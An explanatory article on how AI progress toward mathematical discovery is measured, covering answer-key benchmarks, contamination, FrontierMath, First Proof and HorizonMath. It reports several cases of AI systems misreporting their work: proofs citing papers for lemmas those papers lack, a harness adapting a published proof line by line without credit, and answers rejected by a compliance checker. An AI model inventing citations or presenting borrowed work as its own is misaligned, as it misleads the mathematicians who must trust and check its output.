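# How to Measure AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery

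## Why a test with an answer key cannot show a discovery

Researchers measure the mathematical ability of AI systems mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that every system answers under the same conditions so that their scores are comparable. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on a huge amount of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time. They can now write long mathematical arguments. The early benchmarks, from about 2019 on, consisted of school exercises and competition problems. Large language models have since answered questions that no mathematician had settled, and researchers want to measure something harder, the extent to which AI can discover new mathematics.

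A proof is a sequence of logical steps that leads from accepted assumptions to a conclusion, where a reader can check each step. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed but nobody has proved or disproved. An open problem is any mathematical question with no known complete answer. Many open problems are conjectures, but some ask for a formula, a number, or an object with certain properties.

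### How a benchmark works

OpenAI's GSM8K, from 2021, contains 8,500 word problems for bright middle-school students. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reprints one of them. A private school has one class of 120 students, a public school has two classes each an eighth of that size, and the student must find the schools' combined capacity. The answer is 120 + 15 + 15 = 150. A program extracts the final number from the model's response and compares it with the answer key. Nobody has to read the working, so a laboratory can grade thousands of answers quickly and run the same test on the next model.

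An answer key works only for certain kinds of questions. The checklist in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the evaluation platform MathArena, requires among other things that each question be self-contained and have exactly one answer, in a form software can read. *EternalMath* (2026) likewise excludes problems without a unique, well-defined solution. Somebody must also have the answer before the test starts. MathArena's checklist keeps the test close to current research by excluding questions whose answers follow easily from earlier work, but the paper a question comes from must still establish the answer. A perfect score therefore shows that the model reached answers somebody already had. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) calls human knowledge the "natural ceiling" of such tests.

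Models approached that ceiling quickly. On MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, the best models scored about 5% at its release in 2021 and above 90% by 2024. In 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that even the Olympiad has a fixed syllabus, and every problem is guaranteed to have a solution. In research, by contrast, a conjecture may be out of reach of every known method, or the standard axioms may be too weak to decide it.

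A score also depends on the software around the model, so two scores for "the same model" may describe different systems. Most serious attempts at mathematics now use a harness, which is software that breaks up the task, runs tools and calls the model many times. In Liu's example from the theory of algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro on its own produced a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 inside a harness named Rethlas produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Rethlas sends each draft to a separate checking agent and returns the errors for repair. Liu helped to build Rethlas and chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often a harness helps.

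### Correct, new and significant

*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), an article on AI-guided proofs, lists correctness, novelty and significance among the usual standards for mathematical work. A result can easily meet one of these standards but not another, as the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős show. Erdős left more than 1,200 questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website that marks each as open or solved.

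In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems. Its proof for #397 was correct but not new, because the problem had appeared on a Chinese team-selection test in 2012. For #728, *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum participant with a record of finding forgotten solutions searched the literature and found none. That result was correct and, as far as anyone can tell, new, but Liu considers it minor because known methods were enough. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Nine mathematicians verified the argument, and many consider its method good enough for a top journal.

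An answer key can only show whether an answer is correct. It cannot show that the answer is new, because whoever wrote the key already had it. Matching the key also does not make the question more important, because the question's author settled its importance in advance.

Checking correctness no longer requires an answer key, though. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs so that a computer can check every step. The writer first puts the conjecture into Lean's language as a formal statement. A small core program, the kernel, then accepts or rejects the proof, so the grader doesn't need a reference proof. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research* that acceptance means the kernel has checked that exact text. Whether the text captures the intended theorem, or is new or significant, still has to be judged. Statement fidelity is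 whether a formal statement has the same meaning as the question mathematicians asked. It was hard to judge for #728 because the website's wording was vague and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant.

A theorem's absence from Mathlib, Lean's public library, does not show that the theorem is new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) points out that trivial theorems nobody bothered to record would pass this test, and so would results that mathematicians published years ago in ordinary papers but never translated into Lean. Significance is even harder to automate. When Bloom picked problems for the benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), he asked whether a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He called the choice "very personal and subjective".

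### Two ways for an evaluator not to know

Some problems have no known answer. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks for the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians have narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7. If a model answers "6", nobody can mark it right or wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore split the problem into three conjectures, one for each value, and ask for a proof or disproof.

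In other cases the knowledge exists but the evaluator lacks it. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher who had posed two open problems reports getting only partial progress on them from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Ryan O'Donnell, a colleague in theoretical computer science, then got a solution to one of them from the same model on the first try, but it ran to more than seven pages of mathematics outside his specific area. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes the same situation on a larger scale. The Erdős website holds dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and in several cases the people who submitted them have said they are not qualified to do so.

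More experts would solve O'Donnell's difficulty but not the one posed by Hadwiger–Nelson, where the grader has to be able to check an answer that no one had before. Lean is one way to do this. Another is to pick problems with a generator-verifier gap, meaning that the answer is hard to find but easy to check. One example is finding a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Until August 2026 nobody had one with 668 rows. There are 2 to the power 446,224 ways to fill a grid of that size, so blind search is hopeless. But once Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had produced a candidate, anyone with a computer could check it in moments by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, without knowing the field.

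Most open problems have no such gap, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, because they call for a proof of a general statement, which leaves no object to check.

### Contamination

A model that answers a hard question correctly may have worked out the answer or seen it before. Contamination occurs when a model's training text contains a problem's solution, or most of it. According to *QEDBENCH* (2026), models can recall these solutions, which inflates their benchmark scores. *Soohak* (2026) says exam questions are especially prone to contamination.

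For research problems, a yes-or-no test for contamination is too crude. Tao describes contamination as a matter of degree, and Adamczewski and Bloom describe it as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a published solution. Erdős #397 could belong here, although the existence of a 2012 solution does not prove that the model recalled it. Other Erdős problems have existing solutions too. When Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia went through 700 that the website listed as open, it helped to find solutions to nine of them in obscure papers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports the research team's view that many of the problems had stayed "open" more because the literature was obscure than because they were hard.

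Sometimes an important piece of a solution has been published even though the full solution has not. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes a mathematician who contributed an unpublished problem to a test and found that two AI systems had solved it with a published technique that the mathematician's own solution did not use. Neither system cited the source of the technique.

A model can recombine known results and techniques into something new, which is also how much human research proceeds. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised a lower bound on the share of zeros of the Riemann zeta function that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude drew on decades of work by mathematicians, but no earlier paper contained the result.

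These cases lie on a spectrum of originality. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to an old method, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. Using open problems excludes the least original cases, if the problems really are open, but it doesn't show how much of a solution is original.

### Five answers to "what would show discovery?"

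Some mathematicians would keep the answer key but make sure that no model can have seen it. They use held-out problems, which their authors have solved without publishing the solutions. A model that solves one cannot have copied the solution, and the problem's author knows that an answer exists and roughly how hard it was to find. First Proof, which uses questions from mathematicians' own research, and the original FrontierMath benchmark, which has several hundred unpublished problems, both work this way. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had no part in First Proof, said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that First Proof seemed a much better experiment than any he had seen.

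Other tests use open problems, which have no answer key, and have a computer check the solutions. A solution that passes may be new mathematics, so these tests measure discovery directly. Wang and colleagues built HorizonMath this way, with 113 mostly unsolved problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The open-problem set in *FrontierMath* works the same way. Epoch AI, the research group that made it and tracks AI progress, argues that grading ordinary mathematical papers is laborious and error-prone even for people. Adamczewski and Bloom instead require a proof in Lean, so they can include any conjecture that someone can state formally.

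On another view, the evidence lies in the record of what AI has proved, and artificial tests are irrelevant. A theorem that specialists accept and use is a discovery, whoever or whatever found it. But the record often omits the number of problems attempted, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Tao complains that developers announce successes and not failures, though some report both. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team that tried Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on eight.

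In a rediscovery test, an experimenter withholds from a model everything that mathematicians learned after a certain date, or about a certain subject, and sees whether the model reaches the same results by itself. The evaluator knows what there is to find and how much it mattered, but it is new to the model. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) combines a collection of open research problems with a benchmark for scientific rediscovery.

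The remaining answer is to measure discovery by new questions, definitions and theories rather than by solved problems. Liu divides research into six stages and reserves the word "discovery" for noticing phenomena and proposing conjectures to explain them, with solving as a separate, later stage. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that their benchmark measures only solving. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that finding the right statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result on the way to a theorem) is often much harder than proving it.

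### AI mathematics in December 2026

AI systems now make mathematical discoveries. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from attempts on about 4,000 problems, and on 20 November Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of the prime numbers. The next day the Lean community declared "full confidence" in the proof, as Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reported. But AI systems are still far from routinely solving hard problems that someone else has picked. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 Erdős conjectures and $300 to spend on each, GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other four models settled none.

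## Testing with solved problems whose solutions are unpublished

GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 Erdős conjectures, but this score is hard to interpret because some of the other 66 may be beyond every known method, and no one knows how many. Problems with unpublished solutions avoid this uncertainty, since a person has already solved each one and can report how long it took. Such a test also rules out copied solutions and lets specialists grade the whole argument, including where its ideas came from.

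Testing with these problems also gives a count of failures, which announcements of discoveries often omit. Adamczewski and Bloom list four more things missing from such announcements: the cost, the amount of human help, how much of the solution was already in the literature, and how other models do on the same problem. They say a controlled benchmark provides all of these except the information about the literature. Held-out problems help with that too, because an author who has just solved a problem knows the related work and can often recognise a borrowed argument.

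The two best-known tests of this kind are FrontierMath, where a program checks the answers, and First Proof, where mathematicians read the proofs. First Proof has ten problems at a time.

### FrontierMath Tiers 1–4

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians worked on it, including professors, Olympiad question writers and Fields Medal winners. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

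Every answer is a whole number or a definite mathematical object, such as a matrix or a formula. One sample problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure. The model can write and run Python code, and a script then checks its final answer. Reviewers look for shortcuts and try to keep the chance of a lucky guess below 1%. But nobody reads the reasoning, so a model that infers its answer from a pattern in numerical data gets the same mark as one that could prove the pattern holds.

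At the launch, Epoch AI tested six leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Progress on Tier 4 was slower than on the other tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six of the 48 problems and together solved eight. At that point, all models combined had solved only nine. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Each Tier 4 problem has therefore been solved by some model at least once, but a single run of one model can still score well below 100%, as both GPT-5 Pro runs did.

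The answer key was much less reliable than Epoch AI had believed. At the launch, second reviews of a random sample suggested that about one problem in 20 had an error. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected the set in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%, and *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. GPT-5.4 Pro's scores date from before the correction, so they are not comparable with scores on the new set. The episode also slightly weakens the basic argument for held-out problems, because an author's solution may be wrong, and an automatic grader will then mark correct answers as failures.

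OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see much of it, which led to suspicion that its models had an unfair advantage. When GPT-5.4 Pro was tested, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions. Epoch AI withheld the rest and compared the model's scores on the two groups. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the results are not good evidence that access helped, but the groups are too small to rule out a modest advantage.

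### First Proof, from experiment to benchmark

Most research questions ask for a proof. FrontierMath cannot use such problems, but First Proof consists almost entirely of them. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted the first batch of ten questions in February 2026 (*First Proof*, 2026). The questions had come up in their own research, and each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. They uploaded encrypted answers at the same time, to fix them in advance, and made them readable a week later. In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any system, including one that searched the internet.

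The results were hard to interpret because the organisers did not check how much people had helped the systems, and participants judged the proofs in an online discussion. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that as many as eight of the ten problems had been solved at least partly by AI. The Sociable reported that the publicly available models the organisers tried had produced confident proofs for all ten problems, and that two of these proofs survived expert review.

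The organisers ran every test of the second batch themselves, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe in *First Proof Second Batch*. Contributors submitted problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, and an expert refereed each proof. Contributors also tried their problems on commercial models, under terms that barred the companies from keeping the queries. In the first batch, Google had kept such queries for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. The organisers dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed.

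Four systems then had 24 hours for the ten problems, with no human input. The organisers gave the solutions random animal names, and 30 specialists met at Harvard to review them as if for a journal. Each solution had two or three referees and received one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. A gap in a proof counted as a minor revision if the referee judged that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone needing to review the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof received at least "minor revisions" even if its citations were too poor for any journal, so the pass mark measures correctness rather than scholarship.

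First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) raised the page limit to 12 and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. It also introduced negative scores, so a system does better to submit nothing than a wrong proof. A wrong proof takes an expert hours to read, and Jiang and colleagues note in their survey *From Solvers to Research* that the evaluation now includes this burden. They count a problem as solved when the referees' average correctness score is at least 0.5.

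### Results and costs

Press counts for the second batch differ because the editors' verdicts gave seven of the ten problems a passing solution from at least one system, but no single system passed more than six. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* credited the best model with "six or seven". ProofCouncil, a harness from a team led at ETH Zürich, passed six. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) passed five each, and Princeton's Momus passed one.

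ProofCouncil submitted nothing for Problem 6 because errors in OpenAI's service continued past its time limit. Its main base model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, solved the problem on its own, so the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. First Proof (2026) later described ProofCouncil's nine solved problems in the third batch as two more than before. That comparison must count Problem 6 as solved, since the recorded verdicts show an improvement of three.

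ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at the second batch cost $117, ProofCouncil's cost $3,186, and the UCLA harness's cost $4,799. The UCLA harness solved no more problems than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

In the third batch, in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten problems for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Astra cost about $5 per solved problem. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra along with several other models, cost $1,852 more and solved two more problems, or about $926 for each additional one. That is far less than a month of a mathematician's salary, but First Proof raises the concern that access to computing power could become a barrier to basic research.

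A harness can also make a model perform worse. MerLean, built on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved four problems, three fewer than Astra alone. Anthropic's Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and left some problems unanswered. Humanize spent about $2,000 and solved none. It was the only entrant to use an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All of Humanize's submissions contained major errors, and reviewers thought it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight models are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI measured on general benchmarks. That may well be right, but Humanize tested only one model in one harness, and MerLean's result suggests that the harness could be partly responsible for the errors.

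Citations improved between the batches, but the referees still found them adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

### One problem, four attempts

Problem 3 of the second batch needs little background. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zürich contributed it. Take some coins that each land heads with probability *p*, and give each coin a weight so that the weights add up to 1. On average, the coins that land heads have a total weight of *p*. For which values of *p* is the chance of reaching at least this average always *p* or more, whatever the weights? In symbols, the question is when

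Pr[*w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*v*ₘ ≥ *p*] ≥ *p*

holds for all weights *w*, where *v* is 1 for a coin that lands heads and 0 otherwise.

Small examples rule out most of the larger values of *p*. With two coins of weight 1/2 and *p* between 1/2 and 1, both coins must land heads, which has probability *p*², less than *p*. With three coins of weight 1/3 and *p* between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must land heads. At *p* = 0.4, for example, the probability is 0.352, which is below *p*. This leaves only the values up to 1/3, along with 1/2 and 1.

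If *p* is 1/*k* for a whole number *k*, the inequality does hold. When we deal the coins at random into *k* piles, at least one pile must weigh 1/*k* or more, because the weights add up to 1. The piles are all equally likely to be that heavy, so each is that heavy with probability at least 1/*k*. Any one pile is a random selection of coins with the same probabilities as the set of heads.

The values in between are the hard part. Milojević and Sudakov connected the question to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and only partly proved. The conjecture says that if *n* numbers have a sum that is not negative, and *n* is at least 4*k*, then at least a fraction *k*/*n* of all groups of *k* of those numbers also have a sum that is not negative. Here *k*/*n* corresponds to *p*. A partial result by Pokrovskiy then gives the coin inequality for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.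 The human solution therefore answers only part of the original question, and Milojević and Sudakov suspected that extending it to 1/3 might be as hard as proving the conjecture itself.

Running ProofCouncil on the problem cost $712. The system found counterexamples for the large values and proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k*. It also proved it for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6, which appears to be new. After a small rescaling, its main tool was a case of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, but the system did not identify it as one. If it had, it might have found Pokrovskiy's theorem and the authors' result. All three referees recommended minor revisions and judged the mathematics correct and novel.

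The UCLA harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each produced a purported proof for the whole range up to 1/3. Each proof depended on two lemmas attributed to published papers that do not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. Even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a form of another open conjecture. Momus proved only the 1/*k* case, using an argument that was already in the literature but that it did not cite. It also added a false conjecture. The referees rejected all three.

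An answer key could not have produced these verdicts. ProofCouncil's result and the human one are different partial answers, and neither contains the other. Two of the rejected solutions state a more complete and possibly true answer, and a program that compared final answers might have scored them higher. The example also shows that "seven of ten solved" includes a good partial result.

### What referees catch

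Across the second batch, the referees noticed that AI proofs explained routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hard ones, often just referring to "standard arguments". On Larry Guth's problem in metric geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of Guth's own papers for a theorem that the paper does not contain and that was essentially the statement it had to prove. On Problem 5, about a heat equation with random noise, ChatGPT cited a result as true everywhere when it is true only almost everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference, but a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

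The referees could also recognise originality. ProofCouncil's solution to the same Problem 5 differed from the human one and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees called it essentially flawless.

Problem 2 casts more doubt on the claim that a model cannot copy a held-out solution. Richard Schwartz had recently proved a famous conjecture about the shortest strip of paper that can make a Möbius band. He posed a variant in which the maps bend and stretch differently, so that nobody could apply his theorem directly. Three systems passed, all by translating his published proof into the new setting. ProofCouncil adapted parts of it line by line, including the diagram labels, without citing him. The organisers say that a human who submitted such work would have faced a charge of plagiarism. Schwartz had foreseen that a system might adapt his proof, and recognising that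 an old proof can be adapted is a research skill. But a pass on Problem 2 is much weaker evidence of discovery than a pass on Problem 5, and both count equally in the total of seven.

### Whose difficulty?

Contributors to the second batch had to describe the difficulty of their problems before the tests, and many said how long the solution had taken. These times can be used to check whether problems that took people longer were also harder for AI.

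| Problem | Time the contributors needed | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random heat equation | 4–5 weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | 4–5 months | 2 of 3 |

The two easiest problems for people were also the easiest for AI, but the harder problems ranked differently for the two. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into Problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. No system made substantial progress on Guth's problem, which had taken him about two weeks of part-time work. Five problems are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a system that solves a "five-month problem" can't necessarily do whatever takes a mathematician five months. The organisers'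 explanation is that the systems did best where a problem resembled something already in the literature.

### Objections to First Proof

Tests limited to short proofs leave out much of mathematics. The first batch's organisers conceded that many of their questions were too minor to publish separately. Most were lemmas from longer papers whose main results were, in their view, beyond AI at the time. They limited proofs to five pages because of what AI systems could then handle, and promised to relax the limit. They have since raised it twice, and the best scores still went up. Twelve pages is long enough for a substantial theorem, but many important proofs run to 50 pages or more, and no batch has tested whether a system can sustain an argument of that length.

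Ten problems is also a very small sample. A system with an even chance of solving each problem would solve seven or more of ten about one time in six, so luck could explain why GPT-6 Astra solved seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five. Combining the batches would give a larger sample, but Jiang and colleagues advise against it in *From Solvers to Research* because both the problems and the scoring changed between batches. The organisers defend the small number by saying that suitable problems are scarce, because a typical mathematician might pose and solve only a few a year.

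Each batch also loses most of its value as a test once the solutions are public. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that their harness Ansatz passed all ten problems of the second batch, including Guth's. But their paper appeared four months after First Proof released the solutions, and the judge was an AI model instead of a panel of referees. They acknowledge that AI judging differs from expert validation.

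The tests may soon be too easy to tell the best systems apart. Some model has solved every problem in Tier 4 and in First Proof's third batch. First Proof can replace its problems, and it plans a fourth batch for January 2027 that will test open-weight systems separately. Harder problems will help for a while, and cost, citations and exposition still separate systems that solve the same number of problems. But no test with an answer key can show that a system has gone beyond what people can prove. Epoch AI has a separate set of unsolved problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, for that purpose.

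The remaining objection is that a person has already done an important part of the work by noticing the question, judging it worth asking and stating it precisely. The wording often reveals part of the solution too. Schwartz's problem asked for a proof that a certain number is √3, so no system had to find the number. When the wording left the answer open, Momus twice set out to prove the wrong answer. Every system could also assume, as at the Olympiad, that a solution existed, and here that it took at most eight or twelve pages.

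The organisers agree with most of this. In the first-batch paper, Abouzaid and colleagues write that their test covers only the last and best-defined stage of research. They give the example of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on Richard Hamilton's equations for how such objects change. By June, Abouzaid and colleagues still had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

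## Testing with open problems whose answers a computer can check

Some researchers think a test of discovery should consist almost entirely of unsolved problems, because held-out problems already have human solutions. Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis, adds in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that a problem's open status is a reliable sign of how hard it is.

Answers to open problems are hard to grade. HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems address this by using problems that are hard to solve but whose answers a program can check, a property called a generator-verifier gap.

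### HorizonMath

Wang and colleagues had AI agents search the research literature for candidate problems, and human experts then cut down the list. The resulting 113 problems fall into three classes.

Most of the problems require finding a closed form. Mathematicians can compute some quantity, often an integral, to many decimal places but have no exact formula for it. A program accepts a proposed formula if its value agrees with the computed one to 20 digits, or to as many digits as are reliable.

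In an optimisation problem, the model tries to beat a published record that nobody has proved to be the best possible. In one such problem, the model is given 128 thin triangles with fixed slopes and sets the height of each so that together they cover as little area as possible. A program computes the area and compares it with the record.

Problems in the remaining class require finding an object that nobody has found. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 × 10 grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. One such problem is to find three of these squares so that any two, when overlaid, show all 100 ordered pairs of symbols. To check an answer, the program goes through every row, column and ordered pair.

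Each problem also has a solvability level. The ten problems at level 0 have known solutions and are used for calibration. Level 1 problems look solvable with known techniques, level 2 problems need significant new insights, and solving a level 3 problem would be a major breakthrough. Wang and colleagues assigned the levels themselves and describe them as a rough guide.

The best of the nine model configurations tested, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, solved six of the 103 open problems, three at level 1 and three at level 2. Experts verified all six solutions. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, reported only three new solutions, all from GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol Max also solved seven of the ten calibration problems, which people had already solved. Since it missed the other three, its failure to solve an open problem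 is only weak evidence that the problem is out of reach.

The six successes are also uneven. For the triangles, GPT-5.4 Pro reduced the record area by 4.9%, from 0.1148 to 0.1091. It wrote a program that starts from a few promising arrangements, shifts blocks of triangles, and keeps any change that reduces the area. Numerical optimisation apparently worked on this problem, although Wang and colleagues wanted problems that resist it.

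### From an integral to a formula

One of the closed-form problems comes from a 2024 paper by Daisuke Takahashi on spinors, objects that physicists use to describe particles such as electrons. Takahashi had reduced part of a calculation to this integral:

*I* = (4√2/π) ∫₀¹ [(1 + √*z*)/(1 + *z*)³] · [2*E*(*z*) − (1 − *z*)*K*(*z*)] d*z*

Here *K* and *E* are the complete elliptic integrals, standard functions used to calculate the period of a pendulum and the perimeter of an ellipse. *I* is about 1.77425, but Takahashi gave no closed form for it.

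The model has to return a short Python function that computes *I* from permitted ingredients: fractions, constants such as π, elementary functions, and special functions from a standard library. It may not return another integral, an infinite series or a typed-in decimal. GPT-5.4 Pro's answer was

*I* = Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

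A separate AI model, the compliance checker, first searches the code for forbidden operations. The grading program then evaluates the formula. Its two terms are about 0.92704 and 0.84721, which add up to about 1.77425, and the unrounded sum agrees with the integral to 140 digits.

A formula chosen without regard to the target would almost never match 20 digits by chance. But a formula with enough adjustable coefficients can be fitted to any number, so the prompts reveal at most five significant figures. A model that can run code could still compute more digits itself. The compliance checker rejected 43 of GPT-5.4 Pro's answers that had matched numerically, while eight of the model's solutions were accepted. The checker can also wrongly accept or reject an answer.

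Even a legitimate formula that matches remains a conjecture until someone proves it. Here a proof followed. A series of substitutions turns the integral into 2*E*(1/2) − *K*(1/2)/2, and a classical identity gives the gamma-function form.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's set began in January 2026 with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, which are reviewed by an editorial board of Romik, Thomas Bloom, and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto. For the pilot, Epoch AI asked proposers how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full time for an even chance of solving the problem. Their guesses ranged from one to four weeks up to three to ten years, though many warned that these might be no better than noise.

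The tiers measure how much other mathematicians would care about a solution, which is different from HorizonMath's levels of difficulty.

| Tier | Standard | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Open for at least ten years; at least two independent teams have tried | A general construction of certain networks in Ramsey theory |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy with this as typical output | Surfaces of a certain type with arbitrarily many singular points |
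| Major advance | A typical number theorist, say, would take note of a result in number theory | A polynomial whose symmetries form the group M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any field would want to know | An algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

Bloom expects every mathematician to find some of the choices baffling, and Litt admits that he does not care for some of them himself.

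Each problem has its own checking program, or verifier. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* describes one of the simpler cases. An elliptic curve is given by a cubic equation in *x* and *y*, and its rank is the number of independent points with rational coordinates needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. The record was 29, so a submission consists of five whole numbers that define a curve and the *x*-coordinates of 30 points on it. The verifier computes each *y*-coordinate, confirms that it is rational, and checks that the points are independent. Thirty independent points prove that the rank is at least 30, however they were found.

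Some problems require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can test every number. For these problems, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on numbers that are too large for brute-force search and for which nobody has a construction. Success is strong evidence of a general solution, but not a proof.

Epoch AI gives each new leading model four attempts at each problem, with web search, but publishes no percentage scores. Once someone solves a problem, Epoch AI retires it because later models could look up the answer. Later models therefore face a different and probably harder set of problems. The benchmark can still show which tiers AI has reached.

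### What AI has solved, and who gets the credit

GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first recorded AI solution in March 2026. It settled a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q₂* reports that Claude Fable 5 later solved a "solid result" problem by finding an explicit description of a group that encodes every finite extension of the 2-adic numbers, a number system built on divisibility by 2.

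Three more results came in August. Huang and colleagues found the M₂₃ polynomial, Alpöge's team and Claude found the Hadamard matrix, and Alpöge and Ava Howell, also with Claude, found an elliptic curve of rank at least 30. Three days later, they found one of rank at least 31.

Credit was hard to assign. Epoch AI at first marked the M₂₃ problem as solved by humans, because one of the solvers thought it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was instrumental but did not work alone, and relabelled several problems. It suggests counting problems with this label as solved by AI when an analysis needs a yes-or-no answer about whether AI solved them.

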